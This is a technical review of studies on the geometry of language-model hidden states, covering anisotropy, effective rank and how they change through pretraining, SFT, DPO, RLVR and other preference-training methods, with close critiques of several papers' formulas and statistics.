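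It is less clear how much the models rely on these coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured the change in the model's predictions. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not have a similarly large effect on the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. But *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) cites work by Kovaleva and others in which removing outlier coordinates from BERT damaged the model. These findings can both be true, since a coordinate may affect the predictions, but not in proportion to its size.

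Parupudi found that other measures of similarity improved on cosine mainly in models with outlier coordinates. The experiments used labelled sentence pairs from seven datasets to test 19 ways of comparing vectors in 19 sentence-embedding models with up to seven billion parameters. In ten models, no single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, and the best alternative improved on cosine's rank correlation with the labels by an average of 0.001. In the other nine, the average improvement was 0.055. Comparing only the rank order of the coordinates gave almost all of this gain, presumably because an outlier of 180 then counts only as the largest coordinate.

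When Parupudi removed the leading directions from those nine models' embeddings, cosine recovered most of what it had lost. Parupudi concedes that this also removes any other information in those directions, so the recovery is not conclusive evidence of the cause. Models tuned for comparison by cosine usually had embeddings that were well spread across directions, and plain language models usually did not. But the type of training is an unreliable guide to a checkpoint's geometry, because E5-Mistral was dominated by a few directions despite being tuned for cosine, while multilingual BERT, a plain language model, was not.

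### Clusters inside the cone

A set of embeddings can also look narrow as a whole even when its parts do not. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces among the hidden states of models such as BERT, and argued that the embeddings are isotropic once we account for this structure. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) takes this as a sign that these models can already use the capacity of their embedding space, which would make the global cone less of a defect than is often assumed.

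Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, confirmed this for some models but not for GPT-2. They grouped hidden states into clusters, centered each cluster separately, and computed

$$I = \frac{\min_{u} F(u)}{\max_{u} F(u)}, \qquad F(u) = \sum_i e^{u \cdot h_i}$$

where $u$ runs over the eigenvectors of the uncentered matrix $H^\top H$. A perfectly isotropic cloud scores close to 1. With 20 clusters, BERT's score rose from 0.00005 to 0.26 and RoBERTa's from 0.000003 to 0.60. Rajaee and Pilehvar call this almost isotropic, which is generous for BERT. GPT-2's score stayed at $4 \times 10^{-47}$.

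That tiny number probably exaggerates the difference. The formula exponentiates dot products, so long vectors produce extreme values. Rudman and colleagues found that even multiplying every vector by the same constant changes the score. GPT-2's outliers may account for part of the gap. Still, a plot of GPT-2's centered clusters shows the hidden states stretched along a line, with cosines near zero despite the uneven spread. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that this is why Cai and colleagues, who used cosine, reached a different conclusion about GPT-2.

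The clusters often reflect grammar more than meaning. Many contained punctuation, and verbs were separated by tense. A statistic computed over all the embeddings combines the distances between clusters with the spread within them, so measuring on text with more commas could change the result even if the model stayed the same. Training could also change the result by moving clusters closer together or farther apart without changing the arrangement within each one.

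### Whether attention produces the cone

Rare words don't seem to be the whole cause of anisotropy, because models that read characters or bytes are also anisotropic, even though they have no long tail of rare tokens at the input. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found a substantial mean cosine similarity in at least one layer of CharacterBERT, CANINE, MANTa-LM and ByT5. The models that also predict characters or bytes seemed to be even more anisotropic than the others.

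The cone also appears in speech models and some image models. The speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer. Among image Transformers, BEiT and DeiT were clearly anisotropic in some layers, ViT was only slightly anisotropic, and MiT appeared isotropic. Most image networks that use convolutions instead of attention were also isotropic.

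Godey and colleagues therefore looked at attention. For each token, attention computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vector of every token it can draw on. A softmax turns these dot products into weights. In an untrained transformer block with BERT's initial settings, the output vectors had a slightly higher mean cosine similarity to one another than the input vectors did. Adding the same large vector to every input concentrated more of the attention weight on a few tokens.

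Godey and colleagues found a similar pattern in MultiBERT, a re-creation of BERT with saved training checkpoints. As attention sharpened during training, the average query and the average key drifted along a common line, in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last. They propose that training favours sharp attention and that this distorts the vectors. The evidence from training comes from one run and does not establish which change causes the other. The alignment of the averages cannot sharpen attention by itself, because for a given query, the average key adds the same amount to every dot product and the softmax cancels it. For attention to sharpen, the keys must also differ from one another along the query's direction.

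They also report that in several models the mean cosine does not rise and fall with the length of the average hidden state across layers, and conclude that a shared drift cannot explain all anisotropy. This test is weaker than it looks, because the length of the average determines the mean cosine only when every vector has length 1. A layer with longer vectors can have a longer average without a higher mean cosine.

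Machina and Mercer (2024) replied directly to that paper's title with *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*. They found that the large Pythia models are isotropic, although these are ordinary Transformers trained to predict the next token. They also followed Pythia models through training and found that anisotropy did not develop as earlier theories had predicted. According to their analysis, the large models optimize their final layer normalization for isotropy.

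Godey and colleagues' own results include two exceptions, MiT and ViT, so "inherent" can at most mean a tendency that some models escape. Machina and Mercer's finding also affects how checkpoints should be compared, because the gain in layer normalization can shrink an outlier coordinate and the bias can cancel a shared offset. The "last layer" may therefore look like a cone before the final normalization and a round cloud after it, so hidden states should be recorded either before this step for every checkpoint or after it for every checkpoint.

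### Base models in 2026

Newer work has turned from the vocabulary to what the training loss demands of a hidden state. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*, tracked last-layer hidden states during standard next-token training and saw the effective rank fall quickly while the mean cosine rose. (Li and colleagues found a less simple course in other models, with rises as well as falls.) Their explanation starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state:

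$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = \sum_u p(u)\,w_u - w_v$$

Only the correct token $v$ and the few other tokens with a noticeable probability contribute much to this sum. The loss therefore hardly changes when the hidden state moves at right angles to those tokens' rows. Because the hidden state has thousands of coordinates, it can drift in many such directions.

This shows that the loss permits a collapse, but not why the drift should lead to one, since hidden states that are free to move could just as well spread out. Something else must determine the direction of the drift, perhaps one of the effects of rare words or attention described above.

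Zhang and colleagues constrain the hidden states by adding a second task, in which the last-layer hidden state must predict the next token's vector in one of the model's early layers. In models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, this kept the effective rank higher and the cosine lower. The largest model gained 5.7 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, with about 2% more training compute. The extra task also teaches the model about upcoming tokens, so the better geometry may not be the reason for the higher score.

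*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026) measured nine base models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families in 30 languages. In the last layer of every model, languages with less training text had a higher mean cosine. The rank correlation between cosine and the amount of text was −0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B but only −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B. Amharic did not fit the pattern, probably because it shares no tokens with the other languages. A model's anisotropy therefore varies by language, even before post-training.

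They then continued ordinary next-token training on ten African languages. Averaged over the languages, the last layer's mean cosine fell by 0.105 in the smallest Qwen model and rose by 0.054 in the largest Gemma model, while IsoScore changed by at most 0.004 in any model. When they added a penalty on cosine, the mean cosine of Qwen 3 8B fell by 0.691 but its IsoScore stayed the same to three decimal places, so in current models too, the cone can open without the embeddings using the available directions more evenly.

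### Comparing with the starting checkpoint

A preference-tuned model with a mean cosine of 0.9 may have had the same value before preference training. High anisotropy in the tuned model is therefore not evidence of a preference effect unless researchers also measure the checkpoint where preference training started, using the same method. If SFT came before preference training, the original base model is not an adequate baseline, because SFT may have caused the change. A model from another family is an even worse baseline, given the differences between Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma.

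Two studies that report the same increase in mean cosine, $\bar c$, may also have found very different effects, because the relative change in variance depends on the starting value. For vectors scaled to length 1, the total variance is $1 - \bar c$. A rise in $\bar c$ from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the variance, whereas a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 reduces it by about 1%.

When Meyer and Buys trained a small Qwen model on plain text, its mean cosine similarity fell by at least 0.1, so a drop of 0.1 after preference fine-tuning would be no larger than the drop from plain text.

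## Which way effective rank moves during preference training

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank from the start of pretraining to the end of post-training. In the one post-training chain they measured, it rose during SFT, rose further during DPO and fell during RLVR. *SPINAL* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports that DPO concentrates the spectrum in a model's last layers, which would lower effective rank. Part of this conflict may come from a formula in *SPINAL* that contradicts the paper's interpretation of it.

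### Three phases in pretraining

Li and colleagues ran 15,000 web texts from the FineWeb dataset, each cut off at 512 tokens, through every checkpoint and measured the last token's hidden state in the last layer. To study pretraining, they used two sizes of OLMo-2 and several Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

During pretraining, effective rank first fell sharply while the learning rate was still increasing. OLMo-2 checkpoints from this phase produce repetitive text that ignores the context. The rank then grew two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the "entropy-seeking" phase, and fell again in a "compression-seeking" phase as variance became concentrated in the leading directions. It may have gone through further rises and falls late in OLMo-2 7B's pretraining.

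The phases coincided with changes in what the Pythia models could do. During the expansion, their predictions came to resemble those of a simple lookup model, which finds the longest matching string in the training data and predicts whatever followed it. Accuracy on TriviaQA's factual questions rose mostly during the later contraction. Accuracy on the SciQ science questions was higher at checkpoints with lower effective rank (correlations of −0.62 to −0.89, depending on the model). These correlations don't show that compression helps, but a falling rank doesn't prove that a model has been damaged.

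Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small linear model trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. The model had fewer feature dimensions than classes, and some classes were much more common than others. It learned to separate the common classes first, and its features spread out as it grew more confident about them. It then had no spare dimensions for the rare classes, so it reused existing directions. Each direction grows in proportion to its current size, so the largest grew fastest and effective rank fell. The final contraction disappeared when the classes were equally common or the model had enough dimensions. The same loss can therefore raise or lower effective rank, depending on the data and the stage of training.

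### SFT, DPO and RLVR in one chain

The post-training results come from Tülu 3.1 8B, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues reran the SFT and DPO stages with the published settings to obtain intermediate checkpoints. Effective rank rose steadily through both stages. The spectral exponent fell during DPO, which, like the rise in effective rank, means that variance was spread more evenly. Effective rank then fell steadily during RLVR.

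Each stage is correctly compared with the checkpoint where it began. But the error bars only cover variation from the choice of texts. Li and colleagues say they could not retrain such large models with other random seeds, so the normal variation between two runs of the same DPO recipe is unknown. They checked that their results hold for other corpora, text lengths and sample sizes, but only on pretraining checkpoints.

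Even if the rise during DPO is real, it is not specific to preference training, because SFT produced a rise too. The contrast with RLVR has several possible causes. RLVR uses correctness instead of preferences, trains on answers the model has just generated instead of a fixed set, and was the last training stage.

### How far the contrastive explanation goes

Li and colleagues explain the rise during DPO by analogy with contrastive learning. Contrastive learning trains an image model to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture and different vectors to different pictures. Earlier studies found that this training makes representations more complex, as the network learns more features that tell pictures apart.

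The analogy rests on a short piece of algebra. Write $\hat r(y) = \beta\,g(y)$, where $g(y)$ is again the amount by which training has raised an answer's log-probability above the reference model's. The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big) = -\log \frac{e^{\hat r(y_w)}}{e^{\hat r(y_w)} + e^{\hat r(y_l)}}$$

The right-hand side is a contrastive loss with the preferred answer as the positive example and the rejected answer as the only negative one.

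The algebra is correct, but the form of the loss doesn't determine how the hidden states change. Ordinary next-token training has the same form, with the correct token as the positive example and the rest of the vocabulary as negatives. Effective rank both rises and falls under that loss. SFT also uses it, so the rise in effective rank during SFT doesn't depend on preference pairs.

There is also a difference in what the two methods compare. In contrastive image training, the score is the similarity of two vectors, so the loss directly pushes the vectors of different pictures apart. DPO scores the probability of an answer, and no term in its loss compares the hidden states of two prompts. We can work out what it does to the last-layer hidden state $h$ at the end of a prompt, where both answers begin. If the preferred answer starts with token $a$ and the rejected one with token $b$, the loss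 pushes $h$ in the direction

$$-\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,(w_a - w_b)$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. If both answers start with the same token, there is no push at this position. If most pairs favour the same opening over the same alternative, the pushes are parallel. Parallel pushes of equal size only move the mean, while unequal ones add variance along a single direction and can lower effective rank. Pairs that differ in many ways push in many directions and can raise it. Real training changes weights that all prompts share, so this is a simplification, but it suggests that the preference data matter at least as much as the form of the loss.

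A different theoretical argument predicts compression. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, a separate group from the one that studied Tülu) starts from the optimal policy that RLHF and DPO share. Under that policy, answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had in the reference model, while answers with different rewards move further apart as $\beta$ shrinks. Variation unrelated to reward therefore stays the same size but makes up a smaller share of the total variance. Suppose the log-probabilities vary equally in ten directions, and training multiplies the standard deviation along one of them by five, because it separates good answers from bad ones, and leaves the other nine unchanged. Effective rank drops from 10 to 3.2.

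Li, Zheng and colleagues tested this in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, where they knew exactly which information the reward ignored. After SFT, that information's share of the variance had fallen to 13% of its value in the base model. DPO gave the same result as GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.04. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to each prompt, so we would expect the two to differ if DPO's pairwise loss had its own expanding effect. In nearly all runs, linear probes could still read most of the ignored information from the hidden states, so the compression was mostly a change of scale. The experiment measured share of variance rather than effective rank, and its models are far simpler than Tülu, but it gives little support to the contrastive explanation.

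### Win rates and pass@k

Li and colleagues conclude that SFT and DPO improve a model's fit to its training data but make it less robust on other data. Their behavioural evidence comes from SFT alone. They took OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned one copy of each on the preferred answers in Anthropic-HH, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and another copy on answers from AlpacaFarm. A judge model then compared the two copies on AlpacaEval, a chat test on which the AlpacaFarm version should do well.

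The Anthropic-HH version won 14% of comparisons when it started from an early checkpoint and 9% when it started from a late one. Li and colleagues link the decline to the later checkpoints' higher effective rank, which they think makes models more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. But those checkpoints had also been trained on much more text. This is also the rank of the base model before fine-tuning, so the experiment does not test whether a rise in rank during SFT or DPO makes a model less robust.

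For RLVR, they used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. They generated $N = 512$ answers per problem, counted the correct ones, $c$, and averaged the following estimate over all problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers drawn from the 512 are all wrong. The measure favors a model that is reliably right when $k$ is small, and one that occasionally solves a hard problem when $k$ is large.

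On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR did better than the DPO checkpoint at pass@16 but worse at pass@256. This can happen, for example, on a test with two problems if the model initially solves one in 10% of attempts and the other in 1%, but after RLVR solves the first in half of its attempts and never solves the second. With 16 attempts per problem, the average pass rate would be 48% before RLVR and 50% after. With 256, it would be 96% before and still 50% after.

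Li and colleagues suggest that higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions. Their evidence is that the two declined together within one run, and they call their findings "primarily correlational". Changing the rank while holding the rest of the training constant would be a much better test.

### What SPINAL measured

Das and colleagues compared base and DPO-tuned models from five families: Phi-2, Gemma, Llama 3, DeepSeek and Qwen. Their standard procedure uses 512 prompts from Anthropic-HH in batches of 64. For each layer they fit a power law to the singular values of the hidden states,

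$$s_k \approx C\,k^{-1/\alpha}$$

and discard layers where the fit is poor. They report that $\alpha$ is higher in the last ten layers of the tuned models, and interpret this as a steeper spectrum, with variance concentrated in fewer directions.

The formula in *SPINAL* implies the reverse. At $\alpha = 2$, the 40th singular value is half the size of the 10th. At $\alpha = 4$, it is 71% of the size, so a higher $\alpha$ means a flatter spectrum. That would agree with the rise in effective rank that Li and colleagues found during DPO. However, the paper's abstract defines $\alpha$ as the slope itself, which would make its interpretation right, while its detailed instructions for the calculation use the reciprocal. *SPINAL* can't count as evidence for either direction unless someone recalculates the numbers from the hidden states or confirms from the original code which definition produced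 them.

Das and colleagues also measure how much the model's predictions change from one layer to the next. They apply the unembedding matrix to the hidden states of intermediate layers and get a next-token distribution $p_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. The distance between neighbouring layers is

$$L_\ell = 2\arccos \sum_v \sqrt{p_\ell(v)\,p_{\ell+1}(v)}$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and $\pi$ if they share no tokens. The reported distances are shorter in the last layers of the tuned models, which suggests that the prediction settles earlier.

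Their main result combines the two measures by subtracting the change in $L_\ell/\pi$ from the change in $\alpha$ for each of the last ten layers and adding up the differences. The sum is 0.184 for Phi-2, 0.152 for Gemma, 0.134 for Llama 3, 0.126 for DeepSeek and 0.119 for Qwen. Even Phi-2's sum averages only 0.018 per layer. A positive sum doesn't prove that the spectrum changed, since shorter distances alone could produce one.

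As controls, Das and colleagues made three other versions of Phi-2. The sum fell to 0.051 when they randomized the last ten layers, to 0.063 when they trained a reward model without DPO, and to 0.077 when they spread fine-tuning over all layers. Randomizing layers destroys what the layers had learned, so that control provides little evidence about DPO. The other two are more informative, but they cover only one model. Das and colleagues acknowledge that a base model and its tuned version can also differ in data, compute and training schedule, and that they haven't established whether the pattern holds for RLHF.

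They then combine the sum with two other measures into an overall score, which tends to be higher for models that comply with fewer harmful requests (rank correlation −0.85 over ten models). Five of these are base models and five are tuned, so part of the correlation reflects the difference between the two groups. Calculated separately for each group from the published values, the correlation is −1 among the tuned models and about −0.1 among the base models. The scores are also doubtful, because Phi-2's components give about 0.44 with the stated weights, but its published score is 0.779.

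### Outcome rewards in latent reasoning

A third study, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports a fall in "effective rank" under a very different kind of training. Its models work through a mathematics problem without writing out the steps. Each step's hidden state goes back into the model as the next input, and only the final answer is text. The researchers started with models based on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B that had learned to do this by imitation, then trained them further with a reward for correct final answers, without preferences or a KL penalty.

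They then recorded six reasoning steps per problem, averaged each step over 16 random repetitions, and calculated what is really a stable rank for those six vectors. After centering, six vectors span at most five directions, so the result lies between 1 and 5. The stable rank fell in every combination of model, reasoning method and dataset, with 32 problems per dataset. They also report the angles between consecutive steps for one of the methods, and these angles grew. The two findings are compatible, because the steps can move farther apart while lying closer to a single line.

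Li and colleagues also saw effective rank fall during RLVR, but their statistic describes how thousands of unrelated texts differ from one another, while this one describes the path of a single calculation. A model could take a straighter path through each problem and still spread different problems over more directions.

You et al. also found that pass@8 and pass@16 rose in all 12 settings, by up to 12 percentage points. So a lower rank along the path did not come with worse results from repeated sampling, at least up to 16 attempts. Tülu's RLVR model was also ahead at 16 attempts and fell behind only with many more.

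### Which differences could explain the disagreement

| | Li and colleagues | Das and colleagues | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | SFT, DPO, RLVR | DPO | Rewards for correct answers |
| Baseline | Checkpoint before each stage | Base model | Model trained by imitation |
| Texts | 15,000 web texts | 512 dialogue prompts, in batches of 64 | 32 mathematics problems per dataset |
| Layer | Last | Last ten | States passed between reasoning steps |
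| Position | Last token | Average of all tokens, or last prompt token | Six reasoning steps |
| Centering | Assumed | Described both ways | Within each problem |
| Statistic | Effective rank, spectral exponent | Slope of the spectrum's tail | Stable rank |
| Reported result | Rise, rise, fall | Concentration | Fall |

The first two studies may not conflict at all, depending on how *SPINAL* defined $\alpha$. If it did use the slope itself, something else must explain why DPO appears to expand the spectrum in one study and concentrate it in the other.

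The choice of statistic could explain the disagreement. Das and colleagues leave out the largest tenth of the singular values when they fit the slope, but these values strongly influence effective rank. For example, a centered batch of 64 prompts can have at most 63 nonzero eigenvalues. If these are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and training triples the six largest, effective rank falls from 29 to 14. The fitted slope stays the same because the fit starts at the seventh. The two statistics can also move in opposite directions if the tail gets steeper while the leading directions lose variance.

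The choice of texts is another plausible cause. At the end of a dialogue prompt, the model is about to begin an answer, which is what DPO trains, whereas a web text cut off after 512 tokens usually ends in the middle of an article. DPO might make the openings of answers more alike and still spread out the hidden states for web text. This is a conjecture, since neither group measured a DPO checkpoint on both kinds of text.

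Other differences are less promising explanations for the conflict. Das and colleagues start from the base model, so their comparison includes any SFT that came before DPO. But SFT and DPO both raised effective rank in the Tülu chain, so a comparison with the base model would also have shown a rise there. Centering probably matters little for *SPINAL*, because a large mean mainly affects the leading singular values, which the fit ignores. The last ten layers include the last one, so the choice of layers could explain the conflict only if the last layer behaves differently from the nine before it.

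Checking all of this would take little compute. Someone could run both sets of texts through Tülu's SFT and DPO checkpoints and calculate both statistics at each of the last ten layers.

### Other measurements, and the missing one for RLHF

A few other studies compare checkpoints before and after a training stage, though most measure something other than effective rank. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows OLMo-2-7B through SFT, DPO and RLVR, and tests how well a simple classifier can read information about the context from the hidden states. The classifier's accuracy rose from 79% to 95% at SFT and then levelled off. Out of 400 attempts to recall that information, the model failed 194 times before SFT, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. By these measures, DPO changed very little in a second training chain. In *GRRR* (2026), the singular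 values of the weight matrices also stay almost the same from SFT to DPO in three model families.

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) compare repeated runs, which the Tülu study did not do. They trained Qwen3-1.7B several times with each recipe, changing only the random seed, and measured how much training changed which internal features are active together. On a scale from 0 to 1, the SFT runs differed from the base model by 0.057 to 0.062 and from each other by 0.034 to 0.038. After the same 29 steps, the DPO runs differed from the base model by 0.032 to 0.036 and from each other by 0.030 to 0.033, so DPO changed the model hardly more than a new seed would. These runs were very short and updated few parameters. A full DPO stage like Tülu's may well have a clearer effect, but the size of that effect relative to the variation between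 seeds is still unknown.

Results for reinforcement learning also conflict. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports stronger and more diverse activity along the internal connections of three model families, which doesn't suggest compression. Chen and colleagues note that DPO departed from this trend. By that measure, reinforcement learning diversifies a model and DPO does not, which is the reverse of the effective-rank result in the Tülu chain. The two measures are too different for either result to refute the other.

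Even with the same model and method, the direction in which effective rank moves can depend on the learning rate. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO to operate web pages. At a middle learning rate, the effective rank of a late layer collapsed and the model got worse at its task. At a higher learning rate, the model also failed, but the effective rank stayed the same or rose. In a model twice the size, the effective rank fell to about two, while the top prediction stayed the same in 78% to 95% of cases. In these experiments, neither a fall nor a rise in effective rank is a reliable sign of failure.

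None of these studies measured effective rank during RLHF with PPO, its classic reinforcement learning algorithm. This gap is important because RLHF learns from preferences, as DPO does, but trains on freshly generated answers, as RLVR does. Researchers could address it by training Tülu's SFT checkpoint with PPO against a reward model fitted to the same preference pairs that DPO used. A rise in effective rank would suggest that the fall during RLVR came from its tasks or rewards, whereas a fall would suggest that reinforcement learning itself was the cause.

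## How the change varies by layer, method and model family

If preference fine-tuning has a general signature, it should appear under more than one training method and in more than one model family. Sinha and colleagues made the broadest comparison of methods so far, testing six on three models. They mainly measured how clearly a model's hidden states separate preferred answers from rejected ones. They included PPO, which the studies of effective rank left out, but did not calculate effective rank themselves.

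### Six methods on three models

Sinha and colleagues started from the public chat versions of SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. These models had already been through post-training, so the results describe an additional round of preference training. The researchers trained LoRA updates to the attention weights for one pass through UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with rated answers. Besides PPO, GRPO and DPO, they tested SimPO, ORPO and KTO. SimPO resembles DPO but needs no reference model. ORPO uses the SFT loss plus a penalty based on the rejected answer. KTO uses single answers labelled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs.

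They measured separation with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates. For each of 10,000 pairs of answers, they subtracted the hidden state at the end of one answer from that at the end of the other. The probe then predicted from this difference which answer was preferred, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. (According to the paper's appendix, they used the last token of the prompt, but the two hidden states would be identical there because the model has not yet processed either answer.) The table shows the accuracy at each model's best layer, with the layer number in brackets.

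| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.6% (19) | 84.4% (11) | 89.0% (24) |
| KTO | 92.2% (22) | 95.8% (24) | 97.0% (25) |
| GRPO | 81.8% (19) | 94.6% (13) | 94.8% (20) |
| PPO | 76.6% (18) | 84.7% (11) | 89.0% (22) |
| SimPO | 76.6% (18) | 84.6% (11) | 89.1% (24) |
| DPO | 76.7% (18) | 80.3% (13) | 84.7% (20) |
| ORPO | 76.9% (18) | 78.6% (25) | 85.4% (22) |

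KTO and GRPO made preferred and rejected answers easier to separate in all three models. PPO and SimPO made almost no difference. DPO and ORPO made separation harder in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3. The effect of preference training on this measure therefore depends on the method and, for some methods, on the model family.

The best layer is also an unreliable indicator of where a change happened. PPO moved it from 24 to 22 in Qwen without changing the accuracy, which suggests that several layers perform about equally well and small differences determine which one ranks first.

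It is less certain that the losses themselves caused the differences between methods. Sinha and colleagues tested each method on its own version of UltraFeedback, so KTO's high scores may partly reflect easier test pairs. ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, and the GRPO runs had no KL penalty while the PPO runs did. The fairest comparison is between DPO and SimPO, which shared a dataset, learning rate and batch size. DPO scored about four points lower than SimPO in both Llama and Qwen, so the form of the loss may well matter. Confirming this would take repeated runs with different seeds.

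Two of the paper's explanations don't fit its own set-up. It attributes KTO's result to a setting that penalizes undesirable answers more heavily, but the listed weights for desirable and undesirable answers are both 1.0. It also suggests that training directly on pairwise differences in log-probability damages the separation, but SimPO also trains on such differences and left the separation intact.

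Probe accuracy is also a poor indicator of damage to the model. Qwen started with a score of 7.35 on the chat test MT-Bench. After DPO, it scored 7.39 and had a probe accuracy of 84.7%. After ORPO, its probe accuracy was almost the same, at 85.4%, but its MT-Bench score had dropped to 5.41. KTO raised probe accuracy the most in every model family but didn't raise the MT-Bench score in any of them.

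### Looking for changes in individual features

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions, called features, out of a large set. Sinha and colleagues took the most active feature in each starting model and measured it again after training. ORPO made this feature much weaker in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3. In SmolLM3, GRPO weakened it at layer 17 but not at layer 19.

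They also report that new autoencoders reconstruct the tuned models' hidden states less accurately, and infer that preference training expands the "effective dimensionality" of those states. The published errors don't support this, although an expansion would fit the rise in effective rank that Li and colleagues found during DPO. In Qwen, the error fell from 0.50 in the starting model to 0.23 after DPO, and four of the five tuned models with published errors had lower errors than the starting model. In Llama, the error was about 15 times higher after KTO, but this compares layer 24 of the tuned model with layer 11 of the starting model, so the difference may come from the layer instead of the training.

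A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, so that every feature has one direction in the starting model, $w_b$, and one in the tuned model, $w_a$. Two numbers then describe what happened to a feature:

$$\rho = \frac{\|w_a\|}{\|w_a\| + \|w_b\|}, \qquad \theta = \text{the angle between } w_a \text{ and } w_b$$

A feature with $\rho$ near 0 exists only in the starting model, and one with $\rho$ near 1 exists only in the tuned model. A feature with an intermediate $\rho$ and a large $\theta$ exists in both but has rotated. Under every method, most features existed in both models. DPO tended to rotate these shared features and ORPO tended to weaken them, so the two methods may reduce separation in different ways.

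These results come from a small part of the dictionary, because 94% to 97% of the crosscoders' features were never active. The researchers required each crosscoder to explain at least 75% of the variance in both models, but the KTO and ORPO crosscoders for Llama explained only 71% and 69% of the variance in the starting model.

### Torsion in four pairs of models

*GRAFT*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, claims to find a fingerprint of preference training in four pairs of models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each pair is supposed to be an instruction-tuned model and its preference-trained successor. *MENTIS* (Saha, Raina and colleagues, 2026) describes the same measures and benchmark in more detail and reports the same main figures. The benchmark, LITMUS, has 20,439 prompts labelled safe or unsafe and sorted by concepts such as justice and war.

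Both papers measure "torsion", meaning the rotation of hidden states from one layer to the next. Let $C_\ell$ be the centered matrix of a prompt's hidden states at layer $\ell$, with one row for each of its $T$ tokens. The calculation is

$$M_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\,C_\ell^\top C_{\ell+1}, \qquad S_\ell = \frac{M_\ell - M_\ell^\top}{2}$$

If the next layer only makes the whole cloud larger or smaller, $M_\ell$ is symmetric and $S_\ell$ is zero. Rotation generally makes $S_\ell$ nonzero. T1 is the overall size of $S_\ell$, and T2, the spectral measure, is the variance among the sizes of its nonzero eigenvalues. T2 is high when some planes rotate much more than others. Neither measures rotation alone, because doubling the length of unnormalized hidden states multiplies T1 by four and T2 by sixteen without changing the angles.

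*GRAFT* reports that T2 distinguishes concepts eight times better than CKA, based on coefficients of variation across concepts (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.64 for T2 and 0.08 for CKA. But T2 measures the torsion difference between two models, which is close to zero when little has changed, whereas CKA is a similarity score that is then close to 1. Dividing by a mean near zero makes the coefficient much larger. For example, if two concepts have CKA scores of 0.98 and 0.99, the coefficient of variation is 0.005, but if the same scores are expressed as distances, 0.02 and 0.01, it is 0.33. The eightfold advantage may therefore be poor evidence of which measure is more sensitive.

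Saha and colleagues found that the size of the change in torsion also separates safe from unsafe prompts. In a randomly chosen pair of one safe and one unsafe prompt, the safe prompt shows the larger change 89% of the time, compared with 61% for CKA and 64% for cosine distance. They take this as evidence that preference training does more than teach refusals. But the test only compares types of prompt, so it doesn't show whether torsion distinguishes preference training from other training.

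The change peaks at about layer 14 in Mistral, layer 20 in Llama 3.1 and layer 30 in OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, all of which have 32 layers. For Llama, the peak layer has a standard deviation of 13.4 across prompts. With an average of 20, the largest possible standard deviation is about 15, which would require every prompt to peak at the first or last layer. Most prompts must therefore peak far from layer 20, so the average does not show where the change typically peaks.

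Saha and colleagues attribute the differences in depth to architecture, but Tülu 3 8B peaks at the same depth as OLMo 2 even though it is built on Llama 3.1 8B. The two models share a post-training recipe from Ai2, so if anything the match suggests that the recipe determines the depth.

A more serious problem is that the appendix to *MENTIS* lists the same checkpoint for both sides of the Mistral pair, and likewise for the Llama pair. If that list is correct, both changes should be practically zero, but the reported change on safe prompts was 0.0078 for Mistral, the largest of the four, and 0.0024 for Llama. Either the list is wrong or something other than training produced the numbers. The suggestion in *GRAFT* that DPO works in fewer dimensions than RLHF is also doubtful, because Llama is the only pair labelled as RLHF, and Meta used DPO to train it.

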